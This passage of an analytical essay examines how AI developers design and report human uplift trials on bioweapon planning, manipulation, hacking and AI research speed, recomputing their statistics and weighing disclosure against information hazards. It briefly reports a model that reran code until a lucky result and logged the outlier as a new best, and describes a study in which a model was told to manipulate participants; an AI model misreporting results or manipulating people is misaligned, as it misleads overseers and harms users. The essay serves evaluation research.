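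Comparisons with earlier models are much less certain. Users of the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than users of Opus 4.5, averaging 6.6 critical failures compared with 5.6, even though Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model to date. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, but everyone had 16 working hours according to the Mythos Preview card, so the extra day would have added time to rest or think, not to work.

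Differences between the participants could also be responsible, as each of these groups had only ten people. Something other than the models' ability seems to have shifted the average by about one critical failure, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 was 1.3. Its lead over Opus 4.6 was 2.3, with the same time limits, but Anthropic wrote only that these protocols were better "on average" and did not call the difference significant.

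It did call the lead over the internet-only group significant, in a comparison of 12 people with six. Statisticians describe what a comparison of this size can detect with a power calculation. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is roughly:

2.8 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% cutoff, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. It is unrelated to Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4. With groups of 12 and 6, the square root is 0.5, so the answer is 1.4 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average person with the model ahead of about 92% of the control group. The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still worrying benefit.

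With 25 people in each group, OpenAI's study could detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance cutoff, or about 1.2 at a 0.1% cutoff. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the 5% cutoff takes about 63 people in each group, more than in any developer's biology trial described so far.

Anthropic reported a significant difference despite the trial's low power. In a standard test with groups of 12 and 6 people, the observed difference has to be a little over one standard deviation to be significant. If the true benefit were half a standard deviation, the trial could reach a significant result only by overestimating the benefit at least twofold. A significant result in a trial this small is therefore reasonable evidence that the model helped, provided the groups were comparable, but weak evidence of how much it helped.

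That proviso is serious because the control group may have come from the earlier trial, and the formula accounts only for chance differences between randomly assigned groups.

### Specialists and generalists with Mythos 5

Small numbers are an even bigger problem in the exercise that Anthropic described as its strongest single sign that Claude Mythos 5 might be approaching CB-2. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. They were given the beneficial task of planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent experts graded the plans after 16 hours of work.

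Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic wrote that this suggested the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge."

Counting the possible rankings shows how easily this could happen by chance. There are 20 ways to divide six places between three generalist and three specialist teams, all equally likely if the two kinds of team were equally good. The generalists took first and second place, and their third team came fourth, fifth or sixth, but Anthropic did not report which.

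The sum of the three generalist teams' places measures how favorable a ranking is to the generalists, with a lower total being better. If their third team came fourth, the total is 7, and 2 of the 20 rankings (10%) are at least that good. If it came fifth, the total is 8, and 4 rankings (20%) are at least that good. If it came last, the total is 9, and 7 rankings (35%) are at least that good. So even in the best case for the generalists, a result at least as good would occur one time in ten if there were no real difference between the two kinds of team.

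Anthropic claimed only that the specialists' advantage had disappeared, not that the generalists were better, and the result somewhat supports this. If scores follow a bell curve and specialists with the model still had an advantage of one standard deviation, two or more generalist teams would beat all the specialists about 3% of the time, compared with about 9% for an advantage of half a standard deviation and 20% for no advantage. The exercise therefore makes a large remaining advantage less likely, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

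"Nullified" also implies that specialists would have outperformed generalists without the model. Every team had Mythos 5, so nobody measured that difference. Such a difference is plausible, because specialists usually know more about their own subject. But the task may have depended more on general planning than on knowledge of plant disease, or the generalists may have had better partners. To test the claim, Anthropic would also have needed specialist and generalist teams without the model, to see whether the gap between them was larger.

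The same objection applies to the time saved. The teams needed 16 hours, while graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The large speedup this implies depends on the graders' opinion, because nobody produced the plans without AI.

### Errors in the scores

All of these calculations assume the scores are correct. A confidence interval accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for a rubric that gives points for the wrong things or a grader who misses a fatal mistake.

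The scoring rule alone can change a study's result. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps, because OpenAI reasoned that a basic failure would prevent later success. Walsh noted that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing useful. A model that helped people only with later steps might therefore have had little effect on accuracy scores. Rescoring the answers under another rule would require the full rubric as well as OpenAI's raw data.

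The uplift ratio is especially sensitive to easy points. If the rubric for the Opus 4 trial included four percentage points for things that everyone got right, such as a sensible outline, the averages without them would have been 59% and 21%, and the ratio would have been about 2.8, which is the threshold. If it included ten such points, the averages without them would have been 53% and 15%, and the ratio would have been 3.5. The difference between the groups would have been 38 points either way. Outsiders can't tell how many easy points the rubric contained, because Anthropic has not published it.

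## Design details that could change the result

Besides easy rubric points, hidden influences on the uplift a trial measures include who takes part, what the control group can use, how long participants work and what they are paid. Developers make these choices but seldom explain them in a system card. Much of what outsiders know about how these choices affect results comes from interviews with people who have run such studies.

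Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of these people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two researchers independently sorted each transcript into themes. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more, so the findings are a better guide to uplift studies in general than to what developers do in private.

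Three trade-offs came up repeatedly. A realistic setting makes it harder to keep the control group from using AI, while a tightly controlled task may not resemble real use. A rigorous study can take months or years, and by then the model has changed. Secrecy for security or commercial reasons also prevents readers from judging the study.

Some of the remedies that interviewees proposed require organizations to work together, such as by sharing libraries of tasks and agreeing on what control groups may use. A single team could adopt others, such as testing a task on AI agents before recruiting people, or studying participants' chat logs afterwards. One interviewee suggested using staged product releases as natural experiments, because some customers get a new tool before others. That would work better for studying office tasks than weapons, because a company can't wait to see which customers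 attempt an attack.

A smaller set of interviews covered only biology and chemistry. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for question-and-answer tests and added an appendix on human uplift studies after talking to several people who had run them. They did not say how many people they interviewed, so it isn't clear how common each view is. The field is small, so some people may have spoken to both teams.

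The table lists the main design choices, whether each can raise or lower the measured uplift, and a short disclosure that would help a reader judge it.

| Design choice | Effect on measured uplift | Useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know more than likely attackers | Up or down | Where they came from, their qualifications, any tie to the company |
| Control group uses AI | Down | Blocked sites, monitoring, number of violations |
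| Participants have little skill with AI | Down | Prior experience, and the training each group received |
| Model refuses requests | Down | Exact version, active safeguards, share of requests refused |
| Weak pay or motivation | Up or down | Hourly pay and bonuses |
| Short time limit | Up or down | Working hours allowed and hours used |
| Task is simpler than the real threat | Usually up | Steps left out, help and equipment supplied |
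| Rubric rewards what AI does well | Up | Who wrote it, and the share of points for each part |
| Graders know who had AI | Up or down, depending on their expectations | Blinding, graders per plan, how far they agreed |
| Company sets the threshold after seeing results | None, but the conclusion can change | A dated copy held by an outside body |
| Company leaves some trials out | Up or down, depending on which it publishes | Number of trials run, including unfinished ones |

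### Contractors, employees and cleared staff

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, offers a rare comparison of two kinds of participant. Anthropic employees and contractors from the firm Sepal were both given 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The employees scored an average of 27% with only the internet and 57% with the model, while the contractors scored 24% and 50%.

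The uplift ratio is about 2.1 for both employees and contractors, so using employees seems to have made little difference. But Anthropic did not give the group sizes in the text, and the two groups may have used different versions of the model, since Anthropic tested several. It also called the participants novices without defining the word.

People interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues worried that employees of AI companies have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know far more about the subject. As with the PhD biologists in the Mythos Preview trial, extra subject knowledge could raise or lower measured uplift, but skill with AI tools should raise it. Participants who work together may also share what they have learned, which gives the control group some of the model's help and narrows the difference between the groups.

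Average scores can hide the participants who matter most. One Anthropic employee scored 91% in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, far above the average of any group, though Anthropic added that no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behavior rather than the average user. A company worried about one capable attacker should therefore report its highest scores and describe the people who achieved them.

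### AI in the control group

If people in the control group use AI, their scores rise and the measured uplift falls. In a small trial, very few people doing this can change the conclusion. Suppose the control group in the Claude Opus 4 trial had nine people, and two of them secretly used a chatbot and scored 42%, the average for the group with Claude Sonnet 4. The whole control group averaged 25%, so the other seven would have averaged about 20%. Compared with those seven, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 3.1 instead of 2.5, putting it above Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8. There is no sign that this happened, but Anthropic's description of the trial does not mention any monitoring.

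Participants can also use AI without meaning to. McCaslin and colleagues noted in 2025 that search engines had begun to include AI and that people were using AI to write more of the web. Anthropic said in its Claude Opus 4 card that it measured success against what people could achieve with 2023 tools. Its control group had "basic internet resources," but Anthropic did not say whether these included AI answers in search results. If they did, the trial understated uplift relative to 2023.

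Today's internet may still be the right comparison if the question is what one new model adds to everything already available. But the control group gets better as the models do, so each new model could appear to add only a little even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting the control group's actual score each time, and not only the ratio, would show how much that group has improved.

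The interviewees suggested ways to keep the control group from using AI. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block websites on the network, or recruit the two groups from different places. They can also offer an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their results.

### Skill with AI, and pay

A model helps little if people don't know how to use it. The interviewee from an AI company expected hardly any uplift among complete beginners, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. McCaslin and colleagues write that laboratory participants, for example, may not realize they can upload photographs of their experiments and ask what went wrong. Other participants rely on the chatbot so heavily that they forget to search the internet.

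Whether to train participants depends on what the trial is for. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people use AI now from how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after practice, because they will keep learning after the release. Most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees thought participants in trials of a model's maximum ability should have training or experience with AI.

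In both the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 trials, Anthropic gave participants no specific guidance on using the tools. This probably lowered the measured uplift, unless participants were already skilled at using them. Training can also distort the result, because a lesson that uses biological examples may teach biology as well. If only the AI-assisted group attends, the biology it learns there may raise its scores. Giving both groups the same lesson largely solves this problem.

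The effect of pay is harder to predict. Bored participants may produce very little with a search engine but can still produce a long plan quickly with a chatbot, which would exaggerate the model's contribution. But they may also accept the chatbot's first answer without checking it. Ho and Berg list attackers' greater motivation among the reasons a trial might understate uplift.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest hourly pay that suits participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat, so a company that offers them needs stricter monitoring. Anthropic does not mention pay in its accounts of either trial.

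### Refusals and versions of the model

Refusals usually lower measured uplift, as they may have for the students in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, but they don't always eliminate it. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* reports that novices with AI substantially outperformed novices with only the internet, despite the models' safeguards. A trial with refusals can show how much a protected product helps ordinary users, but it is weak evidence of how much the product would help an attacker who gets around the protections.

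Developers can keep refusals from affecting the result by using a helpful-only model, but readers need to know which version participants used. Anthropic described the model in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial as having its safeguards removed. According to *Anthropic progress from our frontier red team*, a post about the same experiments, the contractors had two preview versions, and a caption labels one of them as helpful-only. If the other version refused more requests, combining results from the two would have lowered the average.

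A helpful-only version can also be weaker than the released model. On one automated virology task, Anthropic found that the final, safety-trained versions of its Claude 4 models outperformed the helpful-only versions it had tested. It did not test this possibility directly for Mythos 5.

The model can also change during a study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone working on a cybersecurity study who noticed that a public model refused more often after an update, with no way to return to the earlier version. Outside researchers need the developer's help to avoid this, but a developer can keep one version fixed for its own trial.

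### Time and task

More time can help either group. If a model mainly saves time, a short limit exaggerates its value, because people with only the internet run out of time before they finish. With a longer limit they can catch up, as they may have done in the Opus 4.5 trial. But real attackers can spend months learning from a model, and a trial lasting a few days can't measure that. Ho and Berg thought even laboratory studies might understate uplift for this reason.

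Reports should give working hours as well as days. The two-day Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial involved 12 hours of work, but Anthropic did not give the hours for the Opus 4 trial.

Judging how well the task represents a real threat is harder. Laboratory participants work with harmless materials and often have equipment for only one of several possible methods. Researchers may give them a protocol to test their practical skills, or give them only a goal and let them work out a method themselves, and these designs measure different things. Ho and Berg warned that a study could overstate uplift if the task is easy or the laboratory already contains things an attacker would struggle to obtain.

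Written plans are cheaper and let participants choose their own approach, but many of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees strongly doubted that they resemble a real threat. A plan leaves out the practical work, where a chatbot may help less. It also leaves out weeks of failed experiments, during which an attacker could keep asking for advice. A study that uses written plans could therefore overstate or understate how much a chatbot helps.

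In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) recommends reading such results with two questions from the journal clubs where scientists discuss new papers: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? For example, if treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated cells, they may be making less of it or breaking it down faster. The measurement is correct either way, but it doesn't show which is happening.

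Batalis applies the same reasoning to AI tests. A model that finds errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help a person work out why a real experiment failed. The test can still be well designed and informative.

In Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, Deloitte scored the plans that participants wrote. The scores support the claim that the model helped these participants write plans that Deloitte rated more highly. Claiming that it would help someone make a weapon requires further evidence about practical skill, materials and persistence. Reassuring results need the same caution, since a model that adds little to a written plan might still help in the laboratory. Readers can use Batalis's questions only if the developer describes the task clearly enough to show what it measured.

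One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking specialists before a trial how much its possible results would reveal about the real world. A company could record their answers and publish a summary without describing the task in detail. Having the answers on record would also make it harder to dismiss the task as unrealistic after an alarming result.

### Rubrics and graders

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial shows how much a grading rubric can affect the result. Anthropic first reported an uplift ratio of about 2.1. Three months later, in the Claude Opus 4 system card, it reported a ratio of 1.53 for the same model under Deloitte's updated rubric. The wording suggests that Deloitte regraded the earlier plans, but Anthropic had run more than one trial and did not say which one it meant.

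Anthropic kept its lower threshold at 2.8 despite the new rubric. If the update had reduced Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion, the old rubric would have given about 3.5 instead of 2.53, and the model would have crossed the threshold. A stronger model may gain its points on different parts of the rubric, so the actual old-rubric figure could be quite different. But a threshold set for one rubric may not suit another, and Anthropic did not explain why 2.8 still applied.

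Rubrics can also favor AI in less obvious ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing, and that a measure may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier. A rubric that gives many points for listing the right steps and few for getting the hardest one right would overstate a chatbot's practical value.

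Blinding the graders stops them from favoring a group on purpose or by habit. It works less well if they can recognize a chatbot's style. OpenAI kept its grader blind in the GPT-4 study, but Anthropic did not say whether Deloitte's graders knew which participants had used Claude.

Expert graders may disagree even when they are blinded. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic described a separate set of 33 questions on biological weapons as unreliable because experts had graded the answers by hand. It gave no similar warning about the uplift trial, which also relied on graders using a rubric, and did not report how closely the graders agreed. Random disagreement makes real uplift harder to detect, while a consistent preference for one group's style shifts the result in that group's favor. If two people graded each plan and the developer published how far their scores differed, outsiders could at least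 see how large the disagreement was.

### Thresholds and unreported trials

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can turn a worrying finding into a reassuring one, even though participants' performance is unchanged. Anthropic wrote that it had "pre-registered" an average of 80% in the assisted group as a sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed stricter safeguards. It also used ratios of 2.8 and 5. The later Opus 4 card included those ratios but not the 80% criterion.

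Opus 4's users averaged 63%, which is 17 points short of 80% but only 7 points short of the 70% needed for a ratio of 2.8. By leaving out the 80% criterion, Anthropic made the result look closer to dangerous. A company trying to avoid safeguards would do the opposite, although the updated rubric may have pushed the ratio down.

Other companies disclosed even less. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear thresholds for any of their individual biology tests. A company that considers its threshold too sensitive to publish could send it to a government institute before the trial, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest. The institute could later check whether the company had changed it.

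Readers also need to know how many trials a company ran. Suppose a model's true uplift is exactly at the threshold, so each trial's result has an even chance of falling below it. If the company ran three trials and published only the lowest result, that result would be below the threshold seven times out of eight. If it published only the highest, the result would be above the threshold just as often.

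Unpublished studies are common enough to matter. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect the other three to be published, because of commercial or security concerns.

It is unclear how many uplift trials Anthropic has run. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, it wrote that it had conducted "two controlled trials" and, a few lines later, "multiple trials" with various versions of the model. In its September 2025 article, it mentioned "several controlled trials" of weapon planning. These may all be trials it has already described, but readers cannot match them to those descriptions. For Claude Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic stated that it had run no uplift trials or other tests with human participants. Anthropic could resolve the uncertainty by stating in every card how many trials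 it ran, even if it ran none.

### What developers stand to gain

Developers have a reason to understate danger, because strict safeguards cost money, can delay a release and may block legitimate customers. Ho and Berg argued that a company might underreport a model's dangerous abilities, or not test them thoroughly, to avoid these problems.

The clearest evidence that companies behave this way comes from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years. They give no example of an AI developer doing this with an uplift trial.

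Companies also have reasons to overstate danger. An alarming result suggests that a company has built something powerful, and strict safeguards make it look responsible. McCaslin and colleagues cite AI companies that tested many versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. These cases involve general ability rather than danger, but they show that companies sometimes exaggerate what their models can do. The argument that companies have exaggerated uplift results is still based only on motive, because there is no documented case.

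Anthropic's decisions fit more than one explanation. In early 2025 it concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need stricter safeguards but predicted a "substantial probability" that its next model would. It then applied those safeguards to Opus 4, even though the trial result was below the threshold. This could be honest caution, and the early warning makes it less likely that the company invented its concern to promote Opus 4. But a company that chooses its own tests and makes the final decision can also make its prediction come true. Readers therefore can't correct a published result by assuming that the company is always biased in the same direction.

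Some details may be missing because the developers were rushed. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers prepare their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams involved. A hurried team can easily forget to say what a plus-or-minus figure represents or how it recruited the control group, whatever result the company wanted.

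## Private human studies of manipulation, hacking and research speed

Some of the details missing from reports on biology trials could help an attacker. Developers also study people using AI for tasks that are safer to describe, such as chatting about politics, breaking into practice computers and doing AI research. Comparing reports on these studies with those on biology trials helps show how much of the secrecy in biology comes from the subject itself.

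### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published with the model in November 2025, briefly describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced people significantly more than the flashcards on most measures, and that the two models did not differ significantly. It also said the results were not near its alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may be reaching a capability threshold.

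Four months later, Google DeepMind researchers published a much fuller account, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It described nine studies with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on investment and one on health supplements.

Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Americans in the policy study, for example, rated their support for police use of facial recognition or for one of two other policies. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to read cards favoring one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For half of this group, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or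 guilt. For the other half, it had instructions not to deceive.

Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and could act on it by donating part of a bonus payment to a campaign group, staking it on their investment strategy or spending it on a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The percentages below come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side the cards or the model promoted.

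| Outcome | Cards | Model told to persuade | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: spent money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect on investment decisions, the only subject in which it significantly changed what people did with their money. Its results on health may have been weak partly because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were more convincing than the cards on the other subjects. A persuasive control condition reduces measured uplift, just as a skilled control group does in a biology trial.

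It isn't clear how much of the effect came from manipulation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it didn't, but almost the same share of people changed sides in both cases. So most of the effect on policy views may have come from ordinary persuasion, or from discussing a subject instead of reading about it.

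### What readers can check

Readers can recompute these results far more completely than those of any Anthropic biology trial. Of the people who started out against the investment the model was promoting, 327 changed sides and 175 did not when the model had instructions to manipulate. With the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not. The odds of changing sides were therefore 327 ÷ 175 with the model and 153 ÷ 282 with the cards, and dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The 95% confidence interval is:

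exp(ln 3.44 ± 1.96 · √(1/327 + 1/175 + 1/153 + 1/282))

This runs from 2.63 to 4.51, exactly as Akbulut and colleagues reported.

The same detail makes mistakes easier to find. According to the paper's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not statistically significant, but the full results list only 12, of which 7 were not significant. The counts of changed and unchanged beliefs about investment total 3,318 people, although only 3,309 took part. Neither error affects the paper's conclusions. The researchers also disclosed that they had corrected a data-filtering error in an earlier version. By contrast, Anthropic changed its Opus 4.5 virology scores, and its account of the trial does not explain why.

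They also reported a weakness in their own methods. The language model they used to spot manipulative techniques in the conversations was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult.

King (2026) announced the study in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and wrote that the company was releasing all the materials needed to run studies with the same method. The paper includes the wording of the cards, petitions and survey questions. About the participants' data, the researchers wrote only that they aimed to release it.

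### What this confirms about Gemini 3 Pro

The full study supports the November safety report's claim that Gemini 3 Pro influences people more than written arguments do. It can't confirm the claim that the model is no more manipulative than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it includes no results for the older model. Readers also can't check the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert thresholds, because neither document gives the thresholds.

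The comparison between the two models was probably weak. Google reported 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the control condition "for each model," but these add up to the study's total of 610. Google presumably divided the 421 between the two models, which would mean about 210 each if the split was even. In the later policy studies, a little over 40% of participants started out against the side being promoted. If the same was true here, only about 90 people per model could have changed sides.

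With two groups of 90, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 0.42 standard deviations, according to the power formula used earlier for the Mythos Preview trial. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens about half the time, this is 21 percentage points. In the later policy studies, the model told to persuade beat the cards by only 14 points. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had improved on its predecessor by 14 points, the November study would probably not have detected it.

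The November study also recruited only in the UK. Akbulut and colleagues later found that results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the original result may not apply to many of the model's users.

### Meta's hacking study

Meta published an early human study of hacking with its Llama 3 models in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs but without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access but no language model, then an hour on a different attack with both internet access and Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining greater control of a machine.

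With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase with or without the model.

Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the study can't separate the model's effect from the effect of practice. Novices may have improved because of what they learned in the first hour. But some people ran short of time in the second hour because they had meetings, which would have hidden some of the model's benefit. If half the participants had used the model first, and the two attacks had been swapped for half of each group, the researchers could have estimated and removed these effects.

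Wan and colleagues listed these problems themselves and acknowledged that they could detect only large effects. They still called the uplift "negligible," which is too strong for a 22% gain with so much uncertainty around it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, called it "insignificant," which could mean small or not statistically significant.

### Hacking tests since 2024

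Developers seem to have published little of this kind since. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) refers to "expert, human-in-the-loop studies" of hacking alongside automated tests, but that phrase could describe experts probing a model without a control group.

Most of the published evidence now comes from models working alone. Google uses hacking challenges as what it calls a proxy for uplift. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, enough to reach an alert threshold, but none of 13 newer ones that simulate a complete attack. Google concluded that the model remained below the company's capability threshold. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's hacking ability, which the company had measured without a human trial. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.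 Outside testers found that it could also complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

Testing the model alone makes more sense for hacking than for biology, because a model can carry out a computer attack itself and the test software can record whether it succeeded. A success is also strong evidence about what a person with the model could do, since that person could let it work alone. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that gets stuck on one step might succeed with a hint from a skilled human. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on the newer challenges therefore doesn't show that a skilled human working with it would fail too. A human study could test this, and would be most useful for models that can do most of an attack but not all.

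### Asking staff whether a model can replace them

Anthropic worries that models could speed up AI development so much that each generation builds the next one faster, so it has asked its own employees to judge how well its models do AI research. In May 2025, four technical staff each spent more than two hours trying Claude Opus 4 on their own research tasks. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher.

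Anthropic had decided to rule out a dangerous level of ability if fewer than half the participants said the model could replace a junior colleague and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below 3×. It reported only the yes-or-no answers, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4 met the productivity condition. There were also only four participants. Even if half of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, four chosen at random would all have said no about 6% of the time.

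In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could be a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought the company already had such a replacement. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic wrote that these numbers would probably fall after a "clarifying dialogue," as they had for the previous release, but that it had not held one this time.

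Follow-up questions can be sensible, because people may understand "drop-in replacement" differently. But questioning only those who gave the worrying answer can lower the count of such answers and cannot raise it. A company should question everyone in the same way and publish the answers from before and after. A simple count may also be the wrong measure, because the one person who said yes might have been wrong or might have been the only one whose job the model could already do. Anthropic did not report what that person had seen.

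Productivity estimates have also risen. Technical staff reported an average gain of about 4× from Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, a result that would probably have failed the condition set for Opus 4. Anthropic did not say how many people this average covers. It argued that research does not speed up as much as staff do, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

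That estimate allows a rough calculation. Suppose progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a gain of 40× is needed to double it. The power is then ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19, and a gain of 4× speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. If the power were 0.5, the same 4× gain would double the pace of progress, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the value it used for this power, which it did not publish.

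Anthropic relied mostly on its daily experience of using Mythos Preview, rather than on the surveys, and acknowledged that outsiders would find this judgment hard to examine. It also published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code many times to get a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the model's limitations, so they can't show how often it succeeds.

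### Employees as judges

Employees are in some ways the best people to ask, because they know what the job involves and can try an unreleased model on real work, which an outsider usually can't. But they also have a stake in the answer. They may be proud of a model they helped build, reluctant to delay its release, or unwilling to believe that software could do their job. Like a company's own incentives, these motives can bias their answers in either direction.

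Anthropic's surveys measure employees' opinions, whereas Meta's hacking study, which also used employees, counted the phases they completed. Anthropic did not report how it chose the 18 people or whether they answered anonymously. An outside organization could run the same survey confidentially and publish the exact questions, which would remove some of the pressure on employees while still drawing on their knowledge.

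### How much the subject explains

Google's two accounts of its manipulation research make the most useful comparison, because the company, the model and the subject are the same. The safety report omits most of the numbers readers need, while the research paper includes pages of them. The subject can't explain that difference, but the researchers had four more months and were writing for other scientists, who expect this kind of detail.

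Companies also withhold information that has nothing to do with weapons, such as an alert threshold for manipulation and the median from a survey of four researchers. Publishing the threshold would give a manipulator little help, and the median would be no use to an attacker. Commercial secrecy explains some other gaps. Anthropic's most direct evidence on research speed was that people, not AI, had produced the main advances behind Mythos Preview, but the company wrote that it could not support this publicly because the details were sensitive research.

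Developers have a better reason to withhold tasks, rubrics and participants' plans in biology studies, since these could contain true information that would help someone cause harm. That risk is a much weaker reason to leave out a control group's size, its average score or the spread of its results. OpenAI published those figures, and the raw data, for its biology study in 2024.

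## Reasons for withholding details and who is entitled to see them

Researchers call true information an information hazard if publishing it could help someone cause harm. Biology trials produce a lot of such information because designing a good trial requires collecting knowledge that an attacker would otherwise have to find alone.

### The case for secrecy

The rubric is the clearest example. Anthropic's virology rubric lists critical failures, which also shows a reader what to get right. The experts who wrote it gathered the possible mistakes and separated the fatal ones from the minor ones, which a beginner would struggle to do even if each item is already somewhere in the scientific literature.

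Results can be dangerous too, because a company that reports which stage of a plan its model improved most also tells attackers what to use the model for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes a related problem, the attention hazard, in which reports on safety tests may make more people aware of how AI might be misused.

Publishing a task can also ruin it as a test. Language models are trained on text from the web, so a later model might have the task and rubric in its training data and do well without the ability the trial is meant to measure. People in the control group could also find the answers with a search engine. Anthropic's comparisons between models on its virology task would mean much less if the answers had been online.

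Contracts and privacy may further limit what a developer can disclose. A consulting firm that designs a rubric may own it, and the developer may have promised participants confidentiality. Such a promise makes sense when few people are qualified to take part. In a group of ten specialists, colleagues could recognize someone from a chat log alone, and a scientist may not want them to know that he or she once planned a biological attack as an exercise.

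Withholding a detail is also reasonable when nobody is sure whether it could help an attacker, because the company can still publish it later but can't withdraw it once people have copied it. A detail that looks harmless alone may be useful to an attacker who combines it with other details or with a more capable model.

### Which details are dangerous

How well these arguments hold up depends on the detail.

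| Detail | Danger if published | Other reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in each group | None apparent | None apparent |
| Meaning of ± figures, name of the statistical test | None apparent | None apparent |
| Range of possible scores | None apparent | None apparent |
| Each group's average score | Very little | None apparent |
| Recruitment, working hours and pay | Very little | Privacy, if the description is very specific |
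| How far graders agreed on total scores | Very little | None apparent |
| Each participant's total score | Very little | Privacy, if readers can link scores to people |
| Scores for each part of the task | Shows where the model helps most | Privacy |
| Prompts and tools used for elicitation | Could help others get more out of the model | Trade secrets |
| Full task and rubric | Could guide an attacker | Leaks into training data, contracts |
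| Participants' plans and chat transcripts | Could guide an attacker | Privacy |

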